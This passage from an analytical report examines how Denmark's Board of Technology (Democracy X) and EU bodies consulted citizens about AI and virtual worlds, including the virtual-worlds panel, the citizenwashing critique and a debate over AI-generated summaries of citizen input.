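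Most were much less keen on AI in their private lives. They avoided using it for feelings or relationships, and called relationships with an AI "fake", "cold" and "superficial". Few came across deepfakes often, but many feared that people would use them for revenge, bullying and blackmail. The women worried more than the men about being targeted.

The organisers also asked what was most important to take into the public debate. Their count of the answers was:

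| What participants asked for | Share |
|---|---|
| More knowledge and public discussion of how to use generative AI | half |
| More attention to recognising and thinking critically about AI-made content | one in three |
| Rules and a clear framework | one in five |
| Teaching in how to use it properly | one in five |
| A discussion of AI's place in relationships | one in ten |
| A ban on deepfakes, or regulation of them | one in ten |

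The questions were open, so these shares show how many students raised a point in their own words. One in ten asked for action on deepfakes, but the other nine did not necessarily oppose it, and a survey that offered regulation as an option would almost certainly have found more support. The answers are better evidence of what was most on students' minds than of how many supported regulation.

Holm and colleagues state that the group was not representative of young Danes. About 62% of participants came from Southern Denmark, and 74% attended general academic upper secondary school. But recruiting through schools brought in students who might never have volunteered for an evening about AI. The organisers wrote the report mainly for teachers, students, schools and researchers, but it also reached the Danish parliament's committee on children and education.

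### An assistant for public services

From February to December 2026, Democracy X is running citizen labs on an AI-based digital assistant that Danish authorities intend to build into their digital services. It is running them with CAISA, the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society, a cluster of Danish universities, and the work is connected to the state's digital taskforce for AI. According to EPTA's *Citizen labs for a an AI based digital assistant*, the labs are meant to find out what citizens hope for and fear from the assistant, and which values and principles should guide its development and introduction.

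The taskforce and the assistant's developers are the obvious users of the results. EPTA's entry lists the purpose, partners and dates, but not the number of citizens, how the organisers choose them or what they have said. It also mentions no commitment from the authorities to follow the advice. The timing at least looks better than it was for many consensus conferences, because citizens can still affect how the assistant works if its developers wait for the results.

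The Norwegian Board of Technology, a separate organisation, held a similar event that is easy to confuse with these labs. It invited 26 randomly selected citizens to discuss AI in public services, and organised the topic around life events such as having a child, looking for a job or needing mental health support.

Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark had meanwhile surveyed Danes on much the same subject. Sandberg, de Vreese and van Dalen (2026), in *Opbakning til AI i det offentlige afspejler forskelle i danskernes erfaringer*, described four situations and asked which AI tools, from a simple chatbot to a personalised assistant, people would use themselves or recommend to others. The sample of 1,300 people was representative by age, gender and region, according to the university.

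Eighty-six percent would use a simple chatbot for help applying for a building permit, but only 58% would use one to identify the symptoms of a skin disease. Support fell as the tools became more advanced and took over more of the case, and it was relatively low for personalised assistants. About a third would let AI decide on a building permit immediately, and about a fifth would let it diagnose them and prescribe medicine. People particularly objected to AI making ethical decisions or final rulings.

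This is a useful warning to the authorities planning the assistant that a chatbot's popularity does not guarantee that people will accept a more personal tool. The survey could also compare groups of people, which a citizen lab is too small to do reliably. Men, people with higher incomes, people on the political right and regular users of AI were more willing to use the tools, while age made no consistent difference.

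But people answering the survey could not change the proposal. Someone who refuses a personalised assistant may object to its access to health records, or may fear that nobody will answer the telephone once it is running, and those objections call for different remedies. In a lab, the organisers can ask which one matters, explain what the system would do and find out whether a safeguard would change the person's mind. They could even use the survey's situations as cases for discussion.

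The survey also partly tests AI 360's warning about inclusion in 2025. In 2026, 19% of Danes were unsure they could keep up with technology over the next five years, and 46% were unsure about the next twenty. Women, people with less education and people with weaker digital skills were less confident. This fits what the experts feared, but one survey cannot show whether the gap has grown since 2019, and people who feel left behind have not necessarily lost access to services.

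The other red flags are harder to test. The experts' summary includes no measure of social cohesion, and its point about inequality was that nobody had a good solution, which is more a judgment on the policies of 2019 than a forecast. A proper check would need figures on who has gained and lost from AI since then, in both income and access to services.

### How a worldwide consultation might work

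The dual-use consultation and EuropeSay were European, and the World Wide Views rounds of 2009, 2012 and 2015 dealt with climate and biodiversity. The case for asking people worldwide about AI is similar to the case for asking them about climate, because decisions in a few countries affect people who have no vote there.

Davies wrote *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* for Connected by Data, an organisation that works to give communities a say over data, after interviews and workshops in mid-2024. The paper sets out five ways to hold such deliberation. Citizens could review the results of AI summits and scientific reports, or meet in an independent global assembly. Organisers could hold a series of separate dialogues around the world, gather contributions through a technology-based "collective intelligence" process, or add AI to the agenda of deliberations already planned.

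The series of separate dialogues is closest to what the Board has done. A central team would prepare the briefing and questions, local organisers would translate them and find participants, and the central team would combine the answers. Davies says organisers must decide, among other things, how to recruit participants, who controls the agenda and how to combine results, and these choices matter a great deal in the Board's own formats.

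Recruiting through local partners, as World Wide Views did, gives each country a mixed group but costs more than some partners can afford. EuropeSay needed little more than a computer and a willing host. Its format would suit a worldwide consultation with little money, but it would leave out people without internet access and fill the meetings with the hosts' friends. Organisers could combine the two approaches by choosing participants by lottery and having them meet in small groups with an online guide. They would still have to decide whether to count each country's answers equally or in proportion to its population.

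The organisers of World Wide Views fixed their questions well before the meetings. This is a bigger problem for AI than it was for climate negotiations, because a question about a particular AI product could be out of date by the day of the vote. Questions of principle, such as whether a machine may make the final decision on someone's benefits or medical treatment, would last longer and be easier to compare between countries.

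## What does its work for the EU show about citizens' influence on policy?

The Board's work for the EU put randomly selected citizens in direct contact with officials drafting policy, but there is little evidence that this changed the officials' plans. The best-documented case is a 2023 panel on virtual worlds, online environments that people enter through virtual or augmented reality. Two researchers who observed it concluded that it mainly built support for policies the European Commission already had. In 2026, three Democracy X staff helped write a study for the European Parliament on digital tools and AI in citizen participation. One of them has since argued against letting AI summarise what citizens think.

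### The panel on virtual worlds

The Board helped to organise the Conference on the Future of Europe, a large consultation in 2021–22. Afterwards, the European Commission, the EU's executive, began holding regular citizens' panels. The first three were on food waste, virtual worlds and learning mobility (studying or training abroad). The Board worked on all three as a contractor, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *EU Citizens' Panels*.

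According to the European Commission's final report on the panel, *European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023), the polling company Kantar Public recruited the citizens, while VO Europe and MCI handled logistics and contact with them. The Board designed the process with Missions Publiques from France, ifok from Germany and Deliberativa from Spain. It also supplied facilitators for the working groups, though both main moderators came from its partners.

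Commission officials took part in most of the important decisions. They sat with the contractors on a steering committee that met weekly. DG Connect, the department preparing the policy on virtual worlds, helped draft the panel's remit and recruit speakers. One of its heads of unit joined five outside experts on the Knowledge Committee, which was responsible for keeping the information balanced.

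In most countries, recruiters dialled random telephone numbers. On average 4.46% of people accepted, so the panel had much the same self-selection problem as the Danish panel on animal welfare. The organisers set quotas for country, gender, age, education and urban or rural residence, and reserved a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25, who make up about a tenth of the EU's population. Of the 150 citizens invited, 140 came at least once and 127 attended the last session. People with primary education or less made up 17% of those at the last session, against a target of 21%.

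The citizens met over three weekends. In February they met in Brussels, where they tried out the technology at an exhibition and made collages of the virtual worlds they hoped for and feared in 2050. In March they met online, inside a virtual world, to hear from experts, choose values and draft ideas for action. In April they returned to Brussels, where 12 working groups wrote 23 recommendations and every citizen rated each one from 1 to 6 on an anonymous ballot.

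Training for teachers scored highest, with an average of 5.5. Using AI to help police virtual worlds scored lowest, at 4.1, and every other recommendation averaged at least 4.8. Even the group that proposed the policing idea wanted the AI to be publicly owned, to follow ethical principles set by an independent body and to assist police officers without replacing them.

### What happened to the recommendations

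The European Commission published its strategy on virtual worlds in July 2023, less than three months after the last session. The final report names five recommendations that the strategy addresses. They concern funding, forums for cooperation, teacher training, health research and EU leadership. The Commission later went further, stating on its follow-up page that the 23 recommendations "directly inspired" the strategy.

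The response to Recommendation 8 shows how loosely EU policy can follow what citizens recommend. The citizens wanted an international police body with specially trained agents, which would cooperate with the EU police agency Europol and national forces. Its officers would tackle crime, step in against bullying and hatred, and advise people who seemed addicted. Persistent offenders could face suspension or permanent expulsion. In response, the Commission lists an observatory at Europol's Innovation Lab, which can inform police about virtual worlds and what they mean for law enforcement but does not provide the officers the citizens requested.

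The follow-up to recommendation 5 came closer to what the citizens asked for. They wanted companies, researchers, legislators, officials and users to meet regularly, by topic, to develop and regulate virtual worlds together. The Commission lists as follow-up a global conference on the governance of virtual worlds, held with the Polish presidency of the EU Council. The conference brought together many of these groups, but it was a single event rather than the permanent forum the citizens described.

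A recommendation can also match a policy without having changed it. Recommendation 19, which the citizens rated 5.4 on average, called for EU rules on when people must identify themselves online and when they may stay anonymous. The Commission pointed to its proposal on digital identity, which was already under way. To show that citizens had changed a policy, the Commission would need to publish what it had planned before the panel or explain what it changed afterwards. Neither the final report nor the follow-up page gives this information. The citizens may have influenced the plans for health research, for example, but the Commission might have funded that research anyway.

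Together, the two documents link 11 of the 23 recommendations to a specific measure. At least seven recommendations asked for binding rules, covering labour rights, consent to data use, repairable equipment, energy, personal data, digital identity and the protection of vulnerable people. The documents link only two of these seven to a measure. One is the recommendation on digital identity. The other called for a mandatory, standard way of showing users what data a virtual world collects, and for this the Commission cites a project that is writing guidance and a code of conduct.

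The Commission argues that existing and proposed EU laws on data, online platforms and AI already contain many of the safeguards the citizens wanted. It also describes the follow-up page as a selection, so it may not have rejected the recommendations missing from it. But a citizen who reads both documents cannot tell which proposals the Commission turned down, or why.

### The charge of citizenwashing

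Petit and Oleart (2026) argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the panel was citizenwashing, the use of citizen participation to make an already chosen policy look legitimate. They attended all three sessions, interviewed organisers, talked to facilitators and participants, and analysed the recommendations and the list of speakers.

In their view, the Commission steered the citizens from the start by asking what should guide the development of "desirable and fair" virtual worlds, which left no room to ask whether the EU should support them at all. The information citizens then received emphasised the technology's uses. Commission staff were the largest group of experts, followed by academics, then company representatives and consultants. A manager from the carmaker Renault spoke, and the organisers showed a three-minute promotional video about the company's "industrial metaverse" without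 offering a critical view of it.

The citizens also had trouble getting basic information. At the end of the first weekend, the experts answered their questions alongside an improv comedy troupe. On the second-to-last day of the process, a participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse, another name for virtual worlds.

Petit and Oleart conclude that the recommendations followed the EU's existing pro-business agenda. As evidence, they wrongly state that only recommendation 12 mentioned binding legislation and only recommendation 13 mentioned penalties for companies. Recommendations 1, 7, 17, 19 and 21 also asked for laws or regulations, and recommendation 19 included sanctions for service providers that broke the rules. The design did not stop citizens from proposing to regulate companies, and they even wanted to deny market access to providers from countries that ignored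 EU labour law.

The better evidence for Petit and Oleart's case is that the Commission left out most of the requests for binding rules when it reported on its follow-up. They also found that the July strategy largely kept the citizens' input separate and used it mainly where it supported the Commission's arguments.

Petit and Oleart's method is good for showing what the organisers presented, who spoke and how they handled questions. There was no second panel to compare, so the method cannot show what the citizens would have recommended after hearing other speakers or answering a more open question. Two observers also couldn't follow 12 working groups at once. The citizens may have agreed with EU policy because the organisers steered them or because they thought it sensible, and Petit and Oleart accept that agreement is not a problem in itself.

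Some of Petit and Oleart's most troubling observations come from a different event, a 2024 panel on AI for 60 Belgian citizens. The organisers changed the choice of experts for the last session because they thought participants had become too critical of AI. Belgium's foreign ministry ran that panel with Missions Publiques, Glassroots and VO Citizen. Petit and Oleart do not name the Board among the organisers, so the episode should not count against it.

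Petit and Oleart cite a strict definition of citizenwashing, in which an authority rules out any serious consideration of what citizens say. The Commission's follow-up was modest, but even that is hard to reconcile with this definition. A narrower criticism is well supported, because DG Connect helped to set the question, find the speakers and check the information, and then decided which answers to use. The Board shares responsibility for the remit, which it helped to draft, though a contractor that depends on commissioned work has limited power to insist on a question its client doesn't want to ask.

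### The study for the European Parliament

The European Parliament's technology panel, STOA, commissioned *EU civic engagement* (Bådum, Ladegaard and colleagues, 2026), a study of how digital tools could involve citizens in EU policy. Three of its ten authors work for Democracy X, and the others come from two German research organisations. They mapped 94 digital tools, examined 11 cases in detail and discussed their preliminary findings with European experts in an online foresight workshop. They finished the manuscript in January 2026, and Parliament published it in May.

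Researchers found that a tool for consulting citizens usually suits almost any topic but only a few kinds of process. The Canadian city of Prince George and a district of Aarhus in Denmark both used software to consult residents on spending. The Danish tool relied on majority decisions, while the Canadian one identified the options that met the least resistance. The same residents could therefore get different results depending on the software, so officials need to decide what kind of answer they want before choosing a tool.

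Combining online and face-to-face methods also made it difficult to decide how much weight to give each. Seattle faced this problem after consulting residents on affordable housing through an online forum with 1,100 users, more than 198 community meetings and a canvass of over 10,000 households. In several of the 11 cases, organisers reported the number of participants and contributions more readily than any effect on policy.

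**Four conditions for influence**

Bådum and colleagues set four conditions for digital participation to have a real effect on EU policy:

- Organisers must tie it to a particular decision, with a clear mandate, a timetable and a plan for feedback.
- The institution needs the staff and procedures to use the results at the right time.
- The design must be accessible, including to people who read poorly or have few digital skills.
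- Policymakers must commit to using the results and report publicly on how they considered them.

The panel on virtual worlds met the first condition fairly well, since it fed into a strategy with a known date. It fell short on the last, because the Commission did not answer each recommendation with reasons. The paper suggests that EU institutions publish such "statements of reasons", which would also make it much easier to tell influence from coincidence.

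The first of the ten policy options is to decide, before a process starts, how much influence citizens will have. Parliament could also set up a permanent body for citizen participation instead of running one-off projects, and the EU could involve citizens at several stages, from setting the agenda to evaluating laws. One institution could run the participation, or all three main lawmaking bodies could run it jointly. A joint arrangement would have more legitimacy, but the three might agree only on a weak mandate. A single institution could promise citizens more influence, though only over its own part of the process.

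The study gives a more favourable view of the European Citizens' Panels than Petit and Oleart do. It states that the panels already follow the OECD's principles for good participation, including representative selection and informed deliberation. This assessment deserves some caution because the Board, now Democracy X, had worked on the panels as a contractor. The study's recommendations would also create work for its authors' field if the EU adopted them. But the study openly criticises the EU's other channels for participation as little known, dominated by organised interests and poor at giving feedback.

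**What AI was doing in these tools**

Most of the 94 tools did not use AI. Those that did usually used it in the background to sort contributions, transcribe speech, translate or write summaries. One exception was Panoramic AI, which used generative AI to help people find information from France's 2022–23 citizens' convention on end-of-life care. In a 2024 consultation in Taiwan, Stanford University's online deliberation platform could manage speaking turns and detect abusive language, but it could not draw out people's reasons as a good facilitator would.

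The study concluded that AI had not yet changed participation much and that "the technology is not there" for large multilingual deliberations. It found no successful use of live automatic speech translation in citizen participation. These conclusions date from January 2026 and rest on AI cases from 2022 to 2024. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so this part of the study is the most likely to be out of date. Its warnings about opaque summaries and unclear responsibility still apply, because a more capable model does not remove either problem.

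### Should AI summarise what citizens think?

Bjørn Bedsted, who co-wrote the study, objects to AI summaries regardless of their quality. In ESMH's *Can digital tools revive European democracy?* (2026), an interview published in June by the European Parliament's science-media hub, he imagines an online event or survey in which everyone writes down an opinion and an AI system turns the answers into a statement of what citizens think. He argues that this takes away citizens' agency, because they are supposed to deliberate, negotiate and define the outcome together. If AI can do that for them, the same logic would make elected politicians unnecessary.

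Better AI would not answer this objection. Even with a flawless summary, citizens would not have to agree on a text themselves, and people often discover what they are willing to give up when they do. But the objection applies equally to summaries written by people, and Bedsted also criticises processes that leave the analysis to officials or researchers. In the panel on virtual worlds, the Knowledge Committee sorted the citizens' early ideas into themes, although the citizens wrote the final recommendations. In the 2024 dialogue with Danish students, the organisers grouped and counted the open answers.

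His comparison with politicians is less convincing. Politicians make binding decisions and answer to voters for them, while a citizens' panel gives advice. An AI summary that citizens can correct before anyone else sees it replaces neither the politicians nor the panel. Some people may accept the conclusion that Bedsted treats as absurd. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The sample was not nationally representative.

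The case for AI summaries is strongest when officials receive more contributions than they can read. The OECD's 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* draws on 50 cases from 22 countries to identify nine uses of AI. One is "sense-making", in which AI sorts large numbers of written contributions and picks out trends and unusual views. Without AI, officials may realistically read only a small sample of the responses to a consultation that receives 100,000. Bedsted's objection has less force there because the respondents never deliberated together. A panel of 150 people can write its own conclusions, so it would lose much more by relying on AI summaries.

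The OECD's position is closer to Bedsted's than this difference suggests. It wants AI to support skilled practitioners and participants, not replace them, and it accepts that AI cannot make up for a missing link between participation and decisions. It also warns that its findings do not generalise beyond the cases it collected.

The Digital Democracy Lab, a series of workshops in 2024, tried a way of using AI that leaves the conclusions to the participants. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning et al., 2026) describes four events in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin with about 70 participants in total, who discussed how the EU could make changes to the labour market fair as AI spreads. They could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, but each group first had to agree on a single question. The chatbot's answer appeared on a shared screen as a dry, one-page policy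 text, and the group discussed what was wrong with it.

Agreeing on a question for the chatbot made people examine their own assumptions. They criticised its answers, noticing omissions and contradictions, and in Madrid and Kraków they found that it could not deal with local problems. This suggests that an AI draft can start a discussion instead of ending it, if the group has the time and the right to reject the draft. Democracy X could try this in small groups such as its 2026 citizen labs.

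The evidence is still limited. The participants included policymakers, economics students and people from the technology sector, and they were not randomly selected. The workshops lasted between two and a half and five hours, did not feed into any decision and had no comparison group working without AI. The findings come from notes and debriefings by the team that ran the events. Other research from the same project found that people often trust AI too much when it writes like an expert, so citizens given a polished summary at the end of a long day might simply approve it.

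Bedsted is much more positive about translation, which he considers a clear advantage of AI. The panel on virtual worlds relied on human interpreters, and the organisers limited each working group to five languages. Good automatic translation could remove that limit and let people from smaller countries talk to a wider range of participants. Automatic translation can also change a speaker's meaning, and Bådum and colleagues warn that AI models may work better in widely used languages. But a mistranslated speaker can often tell from the replies and correct the mistake during the discussion, while someone whose view is left out of a summary written after the meeting may never find out.
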